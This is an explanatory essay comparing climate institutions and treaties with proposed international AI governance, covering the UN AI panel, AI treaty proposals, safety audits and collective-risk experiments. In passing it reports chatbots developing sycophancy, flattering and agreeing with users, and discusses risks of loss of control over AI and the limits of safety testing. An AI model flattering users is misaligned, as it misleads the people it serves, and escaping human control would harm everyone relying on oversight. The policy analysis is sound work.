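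Bremer and Wagner also found that the reports tend to be cautious. Authors have to represent the whole literature, and they give priority to highly certain findings. When they combine many climate models, they cut off the tails, the most extreme results. Some recent weather has been worse than the combined projections, although it fell within the range of individual models. Scientists are right to be slow to assert what they cannot yet support, but a government deciding how much to spend on protection needs to hear about improbable, disastrous outcomes, which include most of the catastrophes that people fear from AI.

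### Two panels for AI

The older of the two AI bodies came out of the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there agreed to back an assessment modeled on the IPCC, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who signed the Manhattan Declaration, became its chair. The body produces the International AI Safety Report. The first full edition, written by 96 experts, appeared in January 2025, and the second, written by more than 100, in February 2026. The report covers only general-purpose AI, and assesses what the systems can do, what risks they pose and how well the safeguards work. About 30 countries, along with the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, named advisers who commented on the drafts. The writers had final control of the text, so no government could remove anything from it.

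The other body is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose financial and other conflicts of interest, but the rules do not bar people who work for AI companies. The panel must write one summary report a year that is relevant to policy without prescribing it, and may add briefs on particular themes. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue, a new annual meeting on AI governance. Its mandate excludes military AI.

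The UN General Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote. But when the Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the panel's members, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence." Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to a state-owned bank. The Inquirer reported that Russia, China and America's European allies all voted in favor.

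The panel has two members from the United States, despite the American vote, and two from China. The vote matters more for what happens to the panel's reports than for its membership. The United States had announced a month earlier that it would leave the IPCC, and most of the frontier developers whose conduct the AI panel has to assess are based in the country.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
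|---|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | Two UN agencies, 1988 | Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| **Mandate** | Climate science, effects of warming and possible responses | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| **Writers** | Hundreds of unpaid scientists, chosen afresh for each cycle | About 100 experts under one chair | 40 members appointed for three years |
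| **Who approves the text** | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair and writers, after advisers comment | The members, by broad consensus |
| **Pace** | A full assessment every five to ten years | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs |

Both AI bodies dropped line-by-line approval, so they can work faster, write more freely and avoid the kind of bargaining that removed Finland's sentence. But no government has formally endorsed their findings. The United Nations panel describes its first report as a broad consensus in which no member has to endorse every point, and adds that it does not represent the views of the UN or of any government.

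### What the UN panel reported

The panel first met in March 2026 and had three months to write a preliminary report, which it published on 1 July. Its members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

The AI panel's central finding is that AI systems are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel cautions that some models may have been trained on the answers to public tests, which is a reason to discount any one score. But the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete has also grown, doubling every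 four to seven months by one estimate.

Many of the people who test these systems work for the companies that build them. The panel found that developers largely design their own safety evaluations, and that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. AI has no equivalent of the rigorous independent assessment that medicines and aircraft have to pass. More than 40 types of governance instrument are in use, from laws to company codes of ethics, but few come with any measure of whether they work.

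The panel also had to assess benefits, and it found that these depend heavily on how people use the technology. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot raised mathematics practice scores by 48%, and an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers raised them by 127%. In a later assessment, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had worked without AI, but the hints largely prevented this. In India, an AI system has screened more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease and saved the sight of thousands, because clinics already existed to treat the people it identified.

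Poorer countries have less influence over AI and often get a worse version of it. The United States has 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and the rest of the world shares 10%. The panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides.

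The panel is brief about the largest dangers. It warns that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control "may lead to catastrophic outcomes," through malicious use or loss of control. It doesn't give a probability or a level of confidence for this. "May" could mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance, and a government would respond very differently to each.

### Where the climate model fits AI badly

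The most obvious difficulty is that AI changes much faster than the climate. In the six years that a climate assessment can take, the planet warms by one or two tenths of a degree, so the older evidence remains useful. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, that length grows about threefold in one year and more than a thousandfold in six. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a panel on the IPCC's schedule would be describing systems that were no longer in use.

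Even a yearly report can be out of date by the time it is published. The first International AI Safety Report stopped taking in new evidence on 5 December 2024. Before it appeared the following month, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3 that were far better than any before, and Bengio had to add a note about them. His team then issued two short updates in the autumn of 2025 instead of waiting for the next edition. The UN panel cited tests in which AI agents beat human researchers on two-hour tasks but did less well on eight-hour ones, and it had to warn readers to treat the results as a minimum because the systems had since improved.

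Working faster leaves less time for checking. The IPCC's long rounds of comment let outsiders see how its authors dealt with criticism. The UN panel produced its report in three months and planned to consult outside experts more widely afterward. It could keep both speed and scrutiny by publishing a short brief on the latest systems within weeks and putting questions that change more slowly, such as the effect of AI on schools or wages, through full review.

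Evidence is also harder for an AI panel to get. Climate scientists rely on thermometers, satellites and ice cores, and oil companies can't withhold those measurements. A few companies hold much of the information an AI panel would like to have, such as how a model behaved in training, what it did in internal tests and which safeguards failed. The UN panel's account of Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds flaws in software, draws on documents from Anthropic. The panel can also cite figures from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with the usual 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Those figures are good evidence, but the panel has them only because Mozilla chose to publish them.

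The resolution limits the panel to reviewing existing research and gives it no power to demand data, so improving its procedures would not solve this. National laws requiring companies to disclose test results or give independent evaluators access to their models would help more. Governments could pass such laws without a treaty, and the panel could then use the resulting information.

Experts also disagree about AI more than climate scientists do about warming. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report found that some experts thought a loss of control over AI was implausible, others thought it was likely, and others thought it was fairly unlikely but serious enough to prepare for. Economists disagree almost as much. The UN panel cites estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years and others that it will raise economic output by 5 to 7%.

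An AI panel could still be useful despite these disagreements, since the IPCC also began when much was in doubt. But the IPCC's physical scientists could draw on a well-tested theory of how carbon dioxide traps heat, and more data steadily reduced their disagreements. AI has no comparable theory linking a measurable quantity, such as the computing power used in training, to the probability of a catastrophe, so nobody can calculate the equivalent of a carbon budget.

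The IPCC's confidence scale might be more useful for AI than its probabilities. A minister who saw a finding marked "medium evidence, low agreement" would know that research exists and that experts read it differently. Researchers could also use a list of such findings to decide what to study, as happened in climate science when doubts about how stable the climate had been led to new studies of ancient climates. The UN's AI panel has started such a list by setting out what it cannot yet conclude, including how far AI makes it easier for private groups to create a pandemic.

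### Critics of an IPCC for AI

Soon after the Bletchley Park summit, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that opposes most regulation, published *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. The institute repeated criticisms that the IPCC's reports are too pessimistic, that pressure to conform drives out skeptics, and that governments can fill the author teams with scientists who share their views. It also feared that an AI panel might end up deciding which models companies could sell.

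Bremer and Wagner heard that the reports tend to understate the danger, which fits poorly with the charge of pessimism. Governments influence who writes the reports because they nominate many of the candidates, but skeptics can register as reviewers, and the authors have to answer them in public. Neither AI body can approve models, and the UN panel's mandate rules out even recommending approval.

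The worry about conformity is harder to dismiss for AI than for climate. Bengio chairs one of the two bodies and co-chairs the other, and the UN report cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main claims, including the evidence dilemma. Readers therefore cannot count agreement between the two as two independent judgments. The UN panel's statement of "broad consensus" also doesn't show which points its members disputed. At the vote in February, Britain urged the members to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure. Publishing signed dissents would go further than publishing a procedure, and would take little extra work.

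Eryk Salvaggio, who studies AI and the humanities at Cambridge, made a different criticism of the report in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026). He noted that the OECD's 2019 definition of AI described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives", while the UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention anyone who sets their goals. The panel also says that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In Salvaggio's account, companies strengthened this tendency by training the chatbots on human ratings, and executives then released them. He considers the IPCC a better example because it has insisted for decades that human activity causes global warming.

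Salvaggio is right about those sentences, and policy based on them could overlook the people who can change things. But elsewhere the panel says that private firms make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and it calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable." Salvaggio also treats behavior as either engineered or emergent, when it can be both. A company may not have intended its chatbot to flatter people, and may even have been surprised when it did, but the company chose the training method and put the product on sale.

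The IPCC is a less helpful model here than he suggests. It attributes warming to humanity in general, and Bremer and Wagner note that research linking a particular heatwave to climate change cannot link that heatwave to a particular emitter. When one government tried to get fossil fuels named as the root cause, another blocked it. The UN's AI panel doesn't need governments to approve its text, so it is freer than the IPCC to say which companies did what.

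At an event in New York on 21 September 2026, reporters asked panel members about warnings that AI could cause human extinction. One such warning came from Jacob Coxon, who said after resigning from Anthropic that the people who build AI think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful," the Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, objected to a debate in which AI either kills everyone or hardly matters. Bengio wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

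This is consistent with the July report. On the day it came out, Ressa said the risks to societies, security and "our species" were too high, and Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Neither gave a date or a probability. Barral's remark deserves more caution because her employer would benefit from a calmer debate. However, the panel's rules require her to disclose that interest, and the argument for studying the evidence is sound whoever makes it.

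The AI panel could have answered Coxon more usefully if its report had contained an estimate, or a statement that the evidence was too weak to support one. When a campaigner exaggerates the effects of warming, a climate scientist can cite a sentence that gives a probability and that 195 governments had the chance to dispute. The AI panel's members could offer only their own opinions, which reporters quoted alongside everyone else's.

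## Climate treaties and proposals for an AI treaty

Two years after the IPCC's first assessment, governments adopted a treaty on climate change. They have since changed its approach twice, first to binding targets and then to voluntary pledges. Proposals for an AI treaty borrow from these designs. Climate negotiators never found a way to keep governments from refusing to join an agreement, or leaving it, when restraint becomes expensive, and the AI proposals face the same problem.

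### Aims first, then binding targets

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change dates from May 1992. A framework convention sets aims and procedures first and leaves binding detail to later protocols. This one committed its parties to keep greenhouse gases in the atmosphere below a dangerous level, but it did not define that level or set national targets for cuts. Parties had to report their emissions and keep meeting. These terms were easy to accept. The US Senate approved the convention unanimously, according to Mexico Business News' *Trump Withdraws US From Landmark Climate Treaty, 65 Other Bodies*, and 198 parties eventually joined.

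Rich countries had also accepted a loose aim of bringing their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. By 1995 many were on course to miss it, and the parties decided they needed firm numbers. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave 37 industrialized countries and the European Union binding targets that together would cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. China, India and other developing countries had no targets, because they had contributed much less to past emissions and were still poor.

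That exemption kept the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, before the negotiators had finished, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the US without also setting commitments for developing countries. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

Kyoto also had trouble keeping the countries that did join. Its main penalty applied to the next round of targets. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 million tons would have to cut an extra 130 million tons in the following period. But each country negotiated its own target for that period, so it could ask for a looser one or refuse to accept any. It could also leave the protocol on a year's notice. Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6% below 1990 levels, but they rose instead. In 2011 its environment minister said that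 buying enough credits from other countries to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Canada withdrew instead, which cost it nothing. Japan and Russia stayed but refused new targets, and the countries that accepted them produced only about 15% of the world's emissions.

The countries that kept their first targets met them as a group, but much of the reduction came from the collapse of heavy industry in Eastern Europe after 1990, and the 2008 financial crisis also helped. Emissions elsewhere grew quickly. Worldwide, emissions rose by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), or by about half in total. A heavier penalty would not have saved Kyoto, because countries could escape any penalty by leaving.

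### Pledge and review

Governments tried and failed to negotiate a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol at Copenhagen in 2009. They settled for a short political accord under which countries listed targets of their own choosing. The Paris Agreement of 2015 turned this into a permanent system of pledge and review, in which each party sets its own commitments. The parties share the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Each party must submit a new pledge every five years, which should go further than the last. Every two years it reports to the others on its emissions and progress, and every five years the parties review their collective progress.

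The Paris Agreement requires each party to make a pledge but not to fulfil it, and its compliance committee cannot punish anyone. This weakness was partly deliberate. China and India would not have accepted targets set by other countries. Because the pledges were not legally binding, President Obama could join without the Senate's consent, which it would have refused.

| | Framework convention, 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Paris Agreement, 2015 |
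|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has targets** | Nobody has binding ones | 37 industrialized countries and the EU | Nearly every country |
| **Who sets them** | – | All the parties, by negotiation | Each country for itself |
| **Cost of missing them** | None | Larger cuts in the next period | Embarrassment |

The UN Environment Programme measures the results every year. Its October 2026 assessment put global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tons of carbon dioxide, about the same as the record set in 2024. Emissions have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, less than half the earlier rate. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the world will still warm by 2.6°C by 2100 if every country delivers its latest pledge in full, and by 2.8°C under current policies. The UN agency no longer thinks the world can avoid passing 1.5°C.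 Countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to bring the temperature back to that level by 2100, but their pledges add up to a cut of 11 to 15%.

Negotiators at COP31, the UN climate conference held in Antalya in November 2026, used a different comparison to argue that the Paris Agreement was working. Their draft decision, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), said that some projections made before 2015 had expected more than 4°C of warming and that the figure was now about 2.6°C. It also said that 163 parties had submitted new pledges. Projected warming has fallen, but the 2.6°C figure assumes that governments will do everything they have promised. The 2.8°C estimate better reflects what they have done so far. Part of the improvement came from solar panels and wind turbines becoming cheap faster than almost anyone had forecast, and nobody can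 say how much higher the projections would be without the treaty.

Projections based on pledges can also get worse. A year earlier, the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* had estimated 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming if countries kept their pledges. It found that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle" and projected that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel 0.1°C of progress.

### The American withdrawals

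The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. It withdrew in November 2020, rejoined under President Biden three months later, and left again on 27 January 2026. President Obama had joined the agreement without asking the Senate to approve it, so any later president could also leave without the Senate's approval.

President Trump went further on 7 January 2026. His memorandum *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) ordered the country out of the 1992 convention itself, along with the IPCC and dozens of other bodies. No other country has announced that it wants to leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. The exit takes effect a year after formal notice and is expected in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

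The US government sent no delegation to Antalya, but many American politicians went anyway. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that Democrats, who had just won the congressional elections, promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility". After two withdrawals, other governments have less reason to trust a promise from one party. Still, no other large emitter has left. Under Kyoto, one big country's refusal to take part gave the others a reason to stop, whereas under Paris each country chose a target it was more or less willing to meet alone. This helps explain both why the others have stayed and why their pledges are too small.

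### Nordhaus's climate club

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, thought that both treaties had failed to deal with free-riding. In *Climate Clubs* (2015) he proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum price that each would charge for carbon emissions at home, such as $25 a ton. The members would put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. Even products that caused little pollution to make would face the tariff, because it is meant to make staying out more expensive than joining.

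Suppose joining would cost a country $10 billion a year and its own cuts would spare it $2 billion in climate damage. Without a tariff, it is $8 billion a year better off outside. If it sells $400 billion of goods a year to club members, and its exporters have to absorb a 3% tariff, staying out costs it $12 billion, so it will join. But if the members buy only $100 billion of its goods, the tariff costs it $3 billion, so it will stay out. A club therefore needs some very large economies among its founders.

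Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divided the world into 15 regions, using tariffs of up to 10% and carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton. He looked for stable coalitions, meaning groups that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider by joining. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions made minimal cuts. Small tariffs produced a large, stable coalition that cut emissions deeply. Members needed higher tariffs to hold the club together when the carbon price was higher.

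The model is good evidence that Kyoto's problem was a lack of incentives and that the incentives need not be enormous, but it is weaker evidence that governments would create them. A uniform tariff would break existing trade rules, as Nordhaus acknowledged, and outsiders might retaliate instead of joining. The European Union has charged for the carbon in some imports, such as steel and cement, since January 2026, but the charge covers few goods and is meant to protect European producers from cheaper, dirtier competitors. The ozone treaty is the main case in which trade restrictions did draw countries into an environmental agreement.

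### A framework convention for AI

The AI proposal closest to the 1992 treaty is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute. It suggests that governments first agree on three aims: to share the benefits of AI, to reduce its global risks and to make legitimate decisions about its future. It lists nine possible protocols, on subjects ranging from access to AI tools to military use. Countries could sign each one separately, so a dispute over how to share profits need not delay an agreement on safety.

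In 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it lets each country decide how to apply the rules to private companies, which build nearly all the leading systems. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want their first protocol to deal with catastrophes, such as the use of AI to make weapons or the loss of human control. It would require states to keep unacceptably dangerous systems out of their territory, enforce common standards on developers and suppliers of computing power, and let inspectors check compliance. The rules for each system would depend on its assessed risk to the world.

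| Assessed risk | What the protocol would permit |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Development without international rules |
| Manageable | Development and use under a license that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | No development until safeguards improve |

A political council would set the boundaries between these tiers, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would write standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. The joint laboratory is supposed to remove the pressure to cut corners, since it would have no competitors. It would also require the United States to hand its companies' most valuable future work to an international body, much as the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have required it to hand over its nuclear technology.

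Much then depends on who assesses the risk. When experts disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that regulators rely on the most cautious estimates within a reasonable range. Experts currently disagree about whether loss of control is likely or implausible, so this rule could place many advanced systems in the upper tiers until developers produced better evidence. That may be wise, but it would settle most of the debate about AI risk in advance, and governments that take the lower estimates seriously would have little reason to sign.

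The proposal also uses other industries as a guide to tolerable risk, such as nuclear power, where the usual limit for severe damage to a reactor's core is one chance in 10,000 a year. This limit would be too lax for AI systems that threatened everyone, because a reactor accident is terrible for one region but doesn't threaten the survival of the rest of the world. If ten AI developers each ran that risk independently, the chance of a catastrophe would be about one in 1,000 a year, or nearly 10% over a century.

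Enforcement is the least finished part of the proposal. The council could apply sanctions, and the agency could recommend responses to a violation, but the procedures "require additional development", as do the incentives for joining. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would start with a core group of countries and aim for universal membership later. Judging by the climate treaties, this could take a long time. Governments took five years to get from the 1992 convention to the Kyoto Protocol, and another seven to bring it into force. To avoid such delays, Cass-Beggs and colleagues want governments to negotiate the safety protocol as quickly as the convention. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who also favor a framework convention, would write deadlines for the protocols and the means of verification into the first treaty.

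### A treaty that stops development only when tests fail

*International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews rival proposals and then proposes a conditional treaty of its own. Most AI would be unaffected, but any model trained with more than a set amount of computation would need audits, and development would have to pause if the auditors found an unacceptable risk. The treaty would cover both civilian and military models. According to the paper, it could work only if the United States and China both joined.

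Public AI safety institutes would examine the models during training, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private firms would check each developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computation each one used. To detect secret projects, governments could track chip sales, look for data centers by their heat and power use, and demand inspections of suspicious sites, as members of the chemical weapons treaty can.

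Computation makes a convenient trigger because regulators can track chips, and larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. But the proposed cutoffs vary widely. The lowest in the review is 10²¹ arithmetic operations and the highest starting point is 10²⁵, 10,000 times as many. Any fixed number would also go out of date. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in three years, so a cutoff of 2 × 10²⁵ would cover it now but miss an equally capable model trained then. Regulators could keep lowering the cutoff, but they would then have to watch many more developers, using smaller and less visible data centers.

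The audit is the harder problem. In 2024 Britain's AI safety institute said that its tests could not certify a system as safe. A model that cannot do something dangerous in a well-designed test is probably harmless in that respect, but one that can answer hard questions about biology may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Officials would often have to decide whether to order a very expensive pause when reasonable people disagree about what the evidence shows. Governments are also unlikely to give foreigners full access to their most advanced models, so each country's institute would mostly examine its own companies. American officials would have to trust a Chinese institute's decision to let a Chinese model continue, and vice versa.

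The states themselves would enforce the pause. If an institute told a government to stop its leading company while a foreign rival was close behind, the government would face the same temptation as Canada did under Kyoto, with more at stake. The review describes trade and a share in the benefits of AI as the most promising incentives for joining, but does not specify a penalty for leaving.

The same review describes a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues that is much closer to Nordhaus's club. An international organization would certify countries that enforce safety standards on their AI developers. To stay certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. These restrictions could work well on countries that import their chips and models, but they would put less pressure on a country that can build both. The club would therefore need both the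 United States and China as founders, since neither could easily use it to bring in the other.

A penalty of this kind must also end when the outsider joins. The American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began in 2022, were meant to keep China behind, so China could not have ended them by adopting better safety rules. As long as the United States uses chip restrictions to protect its lead, China has reason to doubt that they would be lifted in return for safety measures.

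### Several bodies instead of one treaty

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from the view that many of these negotiations will fail for years to come. It recommends a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no central authority. One already exists for climate change, and it includes the UN treaties, the IPCC, development banks, funds for poorer countries, meetings of the largest economies and a network of big cities.

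For AI, different bodies would build scientific understanding, set standards, share the benefits and protect international security. A UN body open to everyone might suit the scientific work, while a small group of capable states could move faster on security. Companies and civil society groups would be full members of some bodies. Governments would start with declarations and voluntary standards, which might later become law. In the meantime, they would have to enforce their own rules, as the European Union does with fines under its AI Act.

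The plan requires little of anyone at first, so it is the easiest of the three to begin. If one body failed, the others could also continue. But the Carnegie Endowment warns that overlapping bodies can leave gaps, and that a dissatisfied country can choose whichever forum suits it or create a new one to undermine the old. These problems are tolerable for technical standards or access to AI tools, where partial progress still helps people. For the most dangerous systems, it is unclear who would stop a developer if every body had assumed that another was responsible.

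### Existing AI commitments as pledge and review

Governments and companies have made many promises about AI without a treaty. Some of these resemble pledges under the Paris Agreement, especially the safety frameworks that frontier developers write for themselves. Each company chooses its own commitments, as each government does under Paris. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks and to explain in them which dangers they would test for and what they would do if a model became too dangerous.

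AI companies' pledges are harder to compare than national climate plans, though. The UN can convert the climate plans into tons of carbon dioxide, add them up and calculate that they lead to 2.6°C of warming. Each AI company defines its own danger levels and tests, so nobody can add up the pledges and calculate how safe the world would be if every company kept them. Nothing requires each version of a company's framework to be stronger than the last, either. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable for a company that fears losing customers to a careless competitor, but it means that one company's lapse can weaken another's promise.

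The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, could in principle provide the review. Like the climate conferences, it hears from a scientific panel. But governments do not have to bring pledges or report on whether they kept them. The United States, which opposed both the Dialogue and the panel, has made its main arrangement elsewhere.

That arrangement is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the companies' voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the signing to praise the administration's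 preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Axios's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The accord's deadlines are much shorter than those in climate diplomacy. The six companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds January dates for control standards and board reviews. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled the minimum standards that the auditors should check.

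Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who would audit the auditors. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is fair because an auditor that depends on a company for its fees has a reason to be lenient. The conditional treaty addresses this by having governments accredit private auditors and reserve the most sensitive tests for public institutes. The White House could do something similar if it gives the accord legal force, which it is considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

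The accord is stronger than the Paris Agreement in one respect, because outsiders are supposed to examine the companies' conduct, while Paris relies largely on what governments report about themselves. But the accord has no shared goal as definite as a temperature limit, and it covers six American companies and none of their Chinese competitors.

China has relied more on law. By early 2024 it had strict, binding rules for AI companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment, including measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Their main purpose was to control information, for example by stopping chatbots from producing content that might subvert state power, and officials had relaxed some of them to avoid holding back the industry. President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues report that China supported a UN-led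 process to create an international institution for AI. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Park summit declaration, which acknowledged that AI carries significant risks and called for countries to work together on them.

China's signature makes it harder to argue that Beijing regards the risks of AI as a Western preoccupation, although a declaration is not an offer to negotiate. China's domestic rules have the force of law, so they bind Chinese companies more firmly than the accord binds American ones. However, neither the rules nor the accord lets either government check what the other country's developers are doing. The two governments could take a first step toward pledge and review without a treaty by reporting each year on the same few questions, such as which models they had tested, who ran the tests and whether a bad result had ever delayed a release.

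## Laboratory games about a shared catastrophe

Whether governments would keep promises about AI depends partly on how people behave when they must pool money to prevent a shared loss. Researchers can't run this experiment on governments, but they have run it on students, using small sums of real money. Other researchers have calculated what self-interested players would do.

### Paying to reduce a risk

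In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and four co-authors published an experiment on what they called the collective-risk social dilemma. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player anonymously paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If it held less, they risked losing all of it. The risk, which they knew from the start, was 90% for ten of the groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the rest. The players could see what the others paid but could not discuss it.

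An equal share of the target is €20 each, or €2 a round.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each can expect if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10%, the groups were right not to pay, since they did better on average by taking the chance. At 50%, paying and not paying gave the same average result. At 90%, success left each player five times better off on average than if nobody had paid, but half the groups still narrowly failed.

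They failed because contributing makes sense only if enough others contribute. If the other five players put in €100 between them, the sixth is better off adding the last €20, which leaves €20 instead of an expected €4. If the others put in only €60, the sixth cannot reach the target even with the whole €40, so any contribution is wasted. A severe risk therefore gave players a reason to cooperate but did not assure them that the others would. A government that doubts an AI catastrophe is likely resembles the 10% groups, because it may decline to contribute even if it trusts everyone else to do so.

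### Uncertainty about the loss and about the threshold

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment designed to find out which kind of scientific uncertainty does the most damage to cooperation. At the University of Magdeburg, 400 students played a game in groups of ten. The instructions did not mention the climate. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

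Before buying chips, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged how many chips they would contribute themselves, but the proposals and pledges were not binding. Some groups knew all the figures in advance. For others, a computerized spinning wheel set the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips) or both after the students had bought their chips.

| What the group did not know | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
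|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

A short calculation explains the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players have bought 135. The tenth player can buy the remaining 15 for €6, made up of €1 for ten cheap chips and €5 for five expensive ones. The player gets €0.75 back, so the net cost is €5.25, and reaching the threshold prevents a loss of €15. The chips would be worth buying even if the loss were only €10, so not knowing its size makes no difference.

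If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip past 100 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the usual €0.05, the buyer gets back €0.20 on a chip that costs €1, while the ten players together get €2. The group would therefore do best to go on to 200, but each player does better by holding back, whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a known threshold, the students were in a coordination game, in which each wants to pay as long as the others do.

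When the students knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they did not know it, about four in five bought fewer, and most said afterward that they had made their pledge in order to encourage others to contribute. Governments that make voluntary climate pledges have a similar reason to promise more than they deliver.

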